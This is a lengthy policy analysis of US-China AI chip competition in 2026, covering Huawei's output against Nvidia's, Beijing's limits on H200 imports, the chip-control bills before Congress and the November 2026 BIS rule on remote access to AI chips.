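China looks fairly self-reliant by market share. The research firm TrendForce forecast in June that foreign suppliers would have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip suppliers would have 56%, and Chinese internet companies' own designs would have the remaining 23%. But American and Chinese restrictions both keep Nvidia's chips out of this market, so the foreign share would have fallen even if Chinese chips had not improved.

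Total computing power is a better measure. The research group Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, mainly by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, an older chip. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. By this estimate, the computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

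The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The H200s can therefore be compared with Huawei's output for the whole year.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that Washington licensed | Up to 750,000 | 85% |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | 68% |
| Beijing's reported limit on H200 approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 23% |
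| Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $25,000 a chip | About 96,000 | 11% |
| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | 880,000 | 100% |

If Beijing had let in every H200 that Washington had licensed, China would have gained almost as much computing power as Huawei could make in a year. Beijing's decision to give up most of that gain is the best evidence that Chinese leaders are serious about self-reliance.

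Beijing has a practical reason to limit imports of Nvidia's chips despite the drawbacks. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia improved CUDA over many years because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the problems. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei if more of them used its chips. Each H200 that Beijing lets in makes it a little easier for them to put off switching. Huang applied the same reasoning to US interests when he said Washington should want Chinese developers to stay on Nvidia's tools.

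### Huawei's best chip and the H200

Huawei's closest competitor to the H200 is the Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the Huawei chip. It gives the unofficial Chinese price for the H200 because few buyers could buy one officially.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 1,979 |
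| TPP | 8,000 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 144, or 96 in a smaller version | 141 |
| Price in China per chip | Above 250,000 yuan | About 750,000 yuan, as part of a server |

The Huawei chip has half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. It should therefore come closer to the H200's performance when running a finished model than when training one, which fits how Beijing divided the work between Chinese and American chips.

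The Huawei chip costs about 31 yuan per unit of TPP, and the H200 about 47. The comparison is rough because the H200 price includes the rest of the server. Still, some buyers seem willing to pay considerably more for the same amount of computing from Nvidia, probably because of the software.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, the Ascend 960, due in 2027, would roughly match the H200's arithmetic speed. The H200 is therefore most useful to China over the next year or so, while Huawei has nothing as fast. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

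Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, and the next one will connect up to 8,192, compared with 72 in a current Nvidia rack. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. But in the larger system, data travelling between distant chips shares connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

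### The shortage of memory

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can move through thousands of short connections. South Korean and American companies dominate production, and the United States has restricted sales to China since the end of 2024.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much depends on this one component:

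- 750,000 chips of a model called the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese companies can supply;
- 430,000 older 910C chips, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

On these figures, 16% of Huawei's chips contain Chinese HBM and 34% contain foreign HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The stockpile is better documented, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

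Even 240,000 chips' worth of Chinese HBM may be too optimistic. No Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume in late November, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

The shortage has already raised prices. In September Huawei was quoting 20% to 50% more for the 950DT than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. So Beijing was turning away H200s, which come with memory installed, while Chinese chipmakers could not get enough memory.

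Supply should improve. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will start 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 in 2026. Under an optimistic assumption about the whole Chinese industry, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

### Yields and foreign machines

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes most of the processors for Huawei's new chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. On that forecast, SMIC has enough capacity, and the difficulty is how many working chips it gets from each wafer.

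That proportion, the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is approximately:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor that covers 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these processors worked, which is an assumption and not a measured figure, the same rate of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. The example helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller pieces of silicon for its AI chips. Its previous AI chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. By the formula, that change would roughly double the yield, from 18% to 35%, but it leaves less room for circuits in each chip.

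SMIC also cannot make its circuits as small as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own versions until after 2030.

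Huawei plans to stack processors vertically in its AI chips from 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without smaller circuits. But stacking also requires foreign machines. Besi, a Dutch company that makes equipment for bonding chips together, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. American controls do not cover most of these bonding machines. For now, China's effort to make its own chips increases its purchases of foreign equipment.

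### What Chinese AI companies wanted

The Chinese government and Chinese AI companies wanted different things. Lee described a division within the government too, between security hawks, who would accept American chips only as a short-term bridge, and officials who put development first. In May she suggested that the size of H200 shipments would show which side was gaining. By that test, the pro-development officials made some gains in August, when the first chips arrived, but the hawks were still ahead in November.

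The companies' orders show that they want Nvidia's chips. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls. At list price the orders were worth more than $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Beijing could still block delivery. If it lets the cards in, its objection to American chips is narrower than the self-reliance argument suggests.

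DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. Chinese developers have since made more use of domestic chips, but Epoch AI writes that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Many got it by renting. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A company that wants to keep that access has reason to stress the harm of losing it. But such a delay would be serious in a field where new models appear every few months, and the new American rule of November 2026 made the loss a real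 possibility.

Renting also made it easier for Beijing to keep the H200 out of the mainland. As long as developers could train models on Blackwell chips abroad, the policy did not leave the country's best AI companies short of computing power. This weakens the idea that Beijing no longer needed American chips, since it may have felt able to refuse the H200 partly because its companies were using better ones elsewhere.

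### Was Beijing holding out for a better chip?

Chinese officials had some reason to think that turning down one offer might get them a better one, since Washington had gone from banning the H20 to offering the much faster H200 in less than a year. There was also demand for Blackwell in China, where unofficial sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server.

But there is no direct evidence of such a strategy. Neither Lee nor Powers-Riggs described the refusal as a bargaining move, and no public Chinese request for Blackwell emerged from the September summit. Blackwell chips would also have made the original problem worse, because a better American chip is harder for Huawei to replace.

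If China held back from buying the H200 as a bargaining move, the move failed, because Lutnick took it as a reason to offer nothing more. If Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, it would let its companies buy that chip freely if Washington ever offered it. If it wanted self-reliance, it would ration Blackwell as it rationed the H200. Beijing may also have had both motives, since waiting for a better offer required no further sacrifice once it had decided to limit imports.

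### The controls that Beijing still had reason to oppose

Self-reliance can explain why Beijing did not ask for more H200s, but not a lack of interest in the controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM, which directly limit Chinese production. Better lithography machines would let SMIC make denser chips, and legal imports of HBM would let Huawei make more chips. The more determined China is to replace Nvidia, the more it would gain from looser controls on both.

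A simpler explanation for why these controls did not become part of a deal is that Washington refused to negotiate over them. Greer had excluded chipmaking equipment, as well as AI chips, from the AI talks before the summit, so even a Chinese delegation that badly wanted relief would have had little chance of getting it there.

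## What did Congress and the policy critics want done about AI chips?

Congress mostly pressed for tighter controls. Members of both parties backed bills to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, track exported chips and keep more chipmaking equipment out of Chinese factories. When Xi arrived, the bills had yet to be added to the annual defence bill, which had stalled until after the November elections. In December, House Republicans published a new text of the defence bill that would limit chip sales to China, but the equipment measure was still in doubt.

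### What critics asked for around Xi's visit

Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to press Republicans for votes on the chip bills, Roll Call reported. At the news conference on 23 September, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said Trump did not have to wait for Congress and "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software out of China. He was right about the hardware, because BIS can tighten its chip rules without a vote.

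Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted Congress to set chip export rules by law instead of leaving them to talks with China in which technology executives took part. She said Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sat at the same dinner table as Trump and Xi the next evening, "should be nowhere near the negotiating table".

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of weakening national security in return for limited Chinese promises on farm goods and critical minerals, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He said China had broken "nearly every trade promise it has made". That was an exaggeration, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that China was on track with its soybean purchases but behind on other farm goods.

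Some Republicans were more supportive of the summit. Senator Steve Daines praised it for bringing stability. He said the United States had more capable AI models than China but was slower to put AI to use, and that it had to keep its lead. IANS did not quote him making any demands about chips.

Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Budd and Democratic senator Tim Kaine wrote to Trump about a separate issue, asking him to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Roger Wicker and Tim Scott, two Republican committee chairmen whose support the chip bills needed, also signed the letter.

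The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had given its advice two weeks before the summit. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, urged the administration to:

- avoid any arrangement to send more of America's most advanced chips to China;
- reject any agreement that weakened existing controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology useful to China's military and intelligence services;
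- keep its power to impose export controls when setting up new trade and investment bodies;
- judge the summit by whether China carried out its earlier promises, not by the number of new agreements.

The administration mostly did what Harding wanted on chips. It announced no easing of chip controls and limited the Board of Trade's first work to non-sensitive goods. But extending the trade truce kept the Affiliates Rule suspended for another two months, which left subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies with easier access to some American technology.

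### The AI Overwatch Act: sales, licences and remote access

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the chips themselves. Its main Senate champion is Jim Banks, a Republican. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the bill's three main provisions as of early December.

The bill would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. At first this would change little, because BIS already presumed denial of license applications for those chips. But BIS can change its own policy, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, and Trump had considered offering China a Blackwell chip in October 2025. While it lasted, a legal ban would prevent him from offering such chips in exchange for concessions from Xi.

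Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, it could do so only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president, who could veto it. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to stop a sale the president wanted. The review would still slow sales and give opponents time to object, whereas in May 2026 the Commerce Department could license H200 sales without waiting for Congress.

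The third provision, backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick, covers remote access. It could affect Chinese developers more than the sales ban would, because in September they could not buy Blackwell chips but could rent them abroad. BIS acted on remote access in November, before Congress had passed anything.

### The Chip Security Act: knowing where a chip is

Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate with strong support from both parties. It would require advanced chips to be able to report their location, and exporters to notify the government if they learned that their chips had been diverted or tampered with. By December, according to Faisal, the bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Warren summed up the idea by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

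One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because an overloaded network also causes delays.

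Location checks help against smuggling but do nothing about remote access. A Chinese developer could rent a Blackwell chip in Malaysia without setting off an alarm, because the chip would still be where the exporter said it was.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. By September, Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Cotton's version in a package of amendments to the defence bill.

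Technology companies tried to stop the bill. On 3 September industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave it out of the defence bill. They argued that it would reinforce foreign customers' belief that they could not trust American products. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the lobbying. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and does not depend on selling chips to them, so it has less to lose from tighter controls than Nvidia does.

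The industry's concern about trust is reasonable, since a foreign government might hesitate to run a hospital or tax system on chips that report to Washington. But Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. On 30 November, Faisal reported, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies abroad would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can track processors so that the US government can audit them. That makes it harder to argue that any tracking would drive customers away, although they may worry less about a company's own software than about a legal requirement.

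Huang gave the bill's supporters more evidence at a televised Senate hearing on 3 December, when he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

### The MATCH Act: chipmaking equipment and the allies

The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. Republican Pete Ricketts introduced it in the Senate with Schumer, Republican Jim Risch and Democrat Andy Kim. Michael Baumgartner is the lead sponsor in the House, according to The Next Web.

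The United States already restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. If their governments allow a sale that Washington would refuse, a Chinese factory can buy from them instead. The bill would close this gap in two steps:

1. The Commerce and State departments would work with allied governments on export controls or licence requirements for equipment going to chipmakers in adversary countries. The allies would have 150 days to bring their rules into line.
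2. If an allied government did not do so, Washington would apply its own export controls and licence requirements to that country's equipment makers.

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. The US government can try to control a machine built in the Netherlands because some of its export rules apply to foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

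The Dutch company ASML has the most to lose. China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue. ASML's deep ultraviolet lithography machines are less advanced than the ones China already cannot buy, but Chinese factories use them to make AI chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon could also lose business.

The bill covers repairs and maintenance as well as new sales. Chinese factories already own many foreign machines, and a machine that breaks down produces nothing until someone fixes it. Negotiators softened the servicing rules during the autumn. ASML and other suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so, Faisal reported. The strictness of the rules would depend on how often BIS granted permission.

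The Dutch government objects to the cost and the method. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do everything they could to stop the bill. Sjoerdsma argues that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export, and he planned to make that case in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation instead of imposing them on each other.

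Just Security's commentary lends the bill support by arguing that equipment controls are more effective than chip controls. It also warns that equipment controls depend on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese cooperation, which Washington should not seek by telling allies to "join us or else". The bill's 150-day deadline comes close to doing that. But voluntary cooperation had left the gaps that the sponsors wanted to close, and American negotiators can cite a deadline when they press allies to act.

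China's Commerce Ministry attacked the MATCH Act in the days before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it an "overstretching of national security". Beijing thus objected specifically to equipment controls, even while it was limiting imports of the H200.

| Bill | Main requirement | Position in September 2026 | Position by 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
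| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; limit remote access; 30-day congressional review of other licences | Due to join the Senate defence bill | New House text of the defence bill requires denial of licences for the most advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Similar House bill approved in committee; Senate version in the planned package | Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill |
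| MATCH Act | Allies to match US equipment controls within 150 days | In the planned Senate package | Leaders had agreed to attach it, but it might slip to 2027 |

### The defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy and authorises military spending for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other measures that might never get their own vote. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains acts on forestry and water projects.

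The House passed its first version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Reports emerged the same month that the Senate's version would include the three chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that China rejected "negative content about China" in the defence bill and that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest.

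The administration, through BIS, had opened the way for H200 sales, while both parties in Congress were preparing to restrict what BIS could allow. Republican leaders had already agreed to include the chip bills in the defence bill, so the senators at the September news conference had little need to win Republicans over. They still needed a vote, and the defence bill was not going to get one before the elections.

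The chip measures gained support in November. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought Congress was more likely to act after allegations of a relationship between Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The allegations also drew attention to Huang's closeness to Trump. A week later, Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argued for passing the defence bill without the chip curbs because he thought they would harm the American AI chip industry.

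Supporters had reason to fear that the measure would be removed late. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. At the December hearing Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed to attach the measures to the defense bill.

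House Republicans then published the text of 8 December. It has two important provisions on chip sales, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency:

- The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.
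- Total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States.

The second provision closely resembles the volume limit in BIS's H200 rule of January 2026. A volume limit makes sense only if some sales continue, so the text seems to allow sales of chips like the H200 while blocking sales of Blackwell chips. The main change for the H200 would be that BIS could no longer raise the limit on its own.

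The MATCH Act was less certain to pass. According to IO+, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad to pass without amendment and that Congress might have to leave it until 2027. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Congress wanted to finish the defence bill by the end of the year, which left about three weeks to settle the dispute over equipment.

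### The advisory on copied models

Critics thought China could get American AI models, as well as computing power, too easily. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but gets examples of good reasoning or code that would be expensive to produce from scratch. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

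Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The method is generally standard, but that does not address the complaint that companies broke their terms of access. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

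The advisory can support either side of the chip debate. Supporters of tighter controls can cite it as evidence that Chinese developers were catching up by borrowing from American models, so their progress does not prove that the chip controls had failed. They can also use it to argue that limiting chips would make the copying harder, because a developer still needs chips to train its own model on the answers it collects.

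A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion, because distillation takes place through ordinary internet accounts, which chip rules do not close. If copying is the main reason for China's progress, as the US official said, American companies might do more by checking their customers than BIS could by blocking exports of another chip. But even with distillation, developers need chips to run their models for millions of users.

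### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China is short of computing power, so each American chip helps a Chinese developer more than withholding it hurts the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chip output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, which supports their argument.

Harding warned against helping China "narrow the compute gap" sooner than it could with its own chips. The Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200. If Washington had licensed 750,000 B200s instead of up to 750,000 H200s, and Beijing had let them all in, China would have gained the equivalent of about 1.7 million H200s, roughly twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

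He also cited analysts who think the United States has 24 to 36 months before China's AI industry overcomes its shortage of computing power and begins selling cheap computing abroad. That period, counted from the date of his paper, would end between September 2028 and September 2029. An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 could end in July 2028, before the shortage does. If the estimate is right, supporters of the AI Overwatch Act should want a longer ban. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will still be years behind Nvidia in 2030 is another reason to want one.

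One objection is that a shortage of chips leads Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Just Security's commentary cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which roughly matched leading American models after training on fewer chips than American companies usually use. This shows that a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models. But chips remain just as useful when methods improve, because a developer that learns to train a model with half as many chips can use the rest to train another model or a larger one. DeepSeek later went back to Nvidia chips.

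Leaks are a more serious problem for the case for controls. Controls do little if companies can smuggle the chips or rent them abroad, and Chinese companies have done both. However, this is at least as good a reason to close the leaks as to drop the controls. The Chip Security Act and McCormick's provision are meant to close them, and their success would depend on whether BIS had the staff and information to enforce them.

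### The case for controlled sales

Supporters of controlled sales would let China buy good American chips but not the best ones. Huang argues that sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. The Just Security commentary adds that sales pay for research and that customers need predictable rules.

The commentary argues that Nvidia and AMD use their revenue to develop the next generation of chips, so losing sales in China could weaken the companies that keep the United States ahead. Nvidia's lost H20 sales in 2025 give an idea of the sums involved. The commentary favors keeping some advanced chips away from military users but letting companies sell more where this does not give up a basic American advantage.

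By the summer of 2026, however, Nvidia's H200 sales in China were negligible, so they contributed little to its research budget. Supporters of sales could answer that the potential market was much larger and that Beijing was holding purchases back. But that also undermines Huang's argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, because Beijing decides how many they may have.

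China's spending also weakens the claim that sales would slow its drive for self-reliance. Just Security reports that Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, has estimated that China has invested the equivalent of the entire US CHIPS Act in its chip industry almost every year since 2014. The act provided about $52.7 billion to support chipmaking in the United States. China began spending on this scale eight years before the first broad US controls on AI chips, so being able to buy the H200 is unlikely to make it stop.

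The argument about predictability is stronger. After Washington's on-and-off ban on the H20, a Chinese company choosing chips for a five-year project could reasonably prefer a slower Huawei chip that Washington cannot suddenly withhold. This supports stable rules more than lenient ones. A ban or volume limit set by Congress would be harder to reverse than a BIS policy, so the defence bill could make the rules both stricter and more predictable.

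### The case for using the controls as a bargaining chip

The US could also offer China access to chips in exchange for concessions. The best evidence that export controls can be used as bargaining leverage is the trade truce, in which both governments suspended some of their controls. The truce eased the threat of a rare-earth shortage for American manufacturers, and Washington could later reinstate the Affiliates Rule it had suspended. Sebastian Mallaby's idea of loosening chip controls in exchange for an AI safety pact would go further.

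The Just Security commentary accepts that access to chips can be useful leverage, but objects to trading chips for soybeans, action on fentanyl or other unrelated concessions. It argues that the Busan summit in October 2025 taught Xi that security controls were for sale "if the price is right". If Washington will trade away one control, Beijing has reason to create new problems, such as a rare-earth shortage, and offer to solve them in exchange for the removal of another. Harding similarly warned Trump not to give up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains.

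Chip sales are also harder to reverse than tariff cuts. If China stops buying soybeans, Washington can raise a tariff again, but it cannot recover 100,000 chips from Chinese data centres. Under a safer deal, Washington would release chips in small batches as China met its commitments, and they would probably be older chips that lose value quickly. The H200 is one such chip, but Beijing was limiting purchases of it, so Washington could not expect much in return.

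China would probably give up more in exchange for Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, but the defence bill and the MATCH Act would make those the hardest concessions to offer. Greer could not offer Blackwell sales during the proposed 18-month ban, even if Trump changed his mind.

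## How did the November 2026 rule tighten the controls after the summit?

The November rule limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent on American AI chips abroad. BIS issued it on 16 November 2026, less than eight weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. A foreign data centre can still rent chips to Chinese customers, but anything above the computing power of about 333 Nvidia B200 chips requires a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

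### Why renting had been legal

The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. It repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because of these opinions, which predate the controls on AI chips, Chinese developers could rent Blackwell chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

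Many people in Washington doubted that BIS had the legal power to stop this. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through cloud services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports a vote of 369 to 22. The Senate had its own version, but IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that it defined cloud services too narrowly.

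Without waiting for the bill, BIS regulated the shipment of chips rather than their rental. Under the new rule, whether a seller needs a licence to send chips to a data centre can depend on who will use them there.

### What triggers a licence

The rule covers AI chips above the existing performance thresholds, including the H200 and B200, and servers that contain them. It also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Many US export rules exempt a foreign-made product if its American content is small enough. This rule has no such exemption, so building the chips into a server in another country does not avoid it.

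A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The rule treats customers from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. It applies based on the customer's headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country, although the website summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

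The limit is a TPP of 12 million, added up across the chips that serve these customers. For B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

A data centre can therefore provide 333 B200s without a licence, but not 334. For the slower H200, the maximum is 757.

The limit is a fixed amount of computing, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 20,000 B200s can rent 300 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, but a small operator with 400 needs a licence to rent out all of them. TPP measures speed, so the limit does not appear to depend on how long the customer uses the chips.

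The limit is low by the standards of AI development. The 75,000 H200s that Washington allowed a single Chinese company to buy in May have 99 times the computing power that a data centre may provide without a licence under the new rule.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between sites that work together, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites important subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

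A Chinese developer might still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected companies. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. It would work better for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users. The limit therefore probably restricts training more than everyday use.

### The exemption for online shops and social media

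The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted "commercial recommender systems", which predict what product a shopper might buy or which video a user might watch next. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of businesses that use them. BIS decided that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

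The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, not on what kind of company rents them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could rent 1,000 B200s to recommend videos, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data-centre operator may not know exactly what its customer is running, so this exemption may be one of the harder parts of the rule to enforce.

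### Who has to apply, and by when

The person responsible for the licence depends on when the Chinese customer arrives.

If the seller knows before shipping that a data centre will exceed the limit, it needs the licence. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so deliberately avoiding the question is no defence. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to check their customers carefully, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

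If the data centre takes on the Chinese customer later, its owner or operator may need the licence instead, whether or not any chips move. US export law treats a change in the use of a controlled product within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS can require a licence for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

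Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so a slow decision could cause an operator to miss the deadline. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which seems to threaten its supply of new chips more than its use of the ones it has.

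That is one of the legally weaker parts of the rule, because many operators bought their chips when BIS's published position was that the controls did not cover cloud computing. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. An operator accused of breaking the old rules could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

BIS will decide applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, under which a Chinese company seeking to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Officials could use the new licences to ration remote access without ending it. How much the rule hurts Chinese developers such as Moonshot will depend largely on how many of these applications BIS approves.

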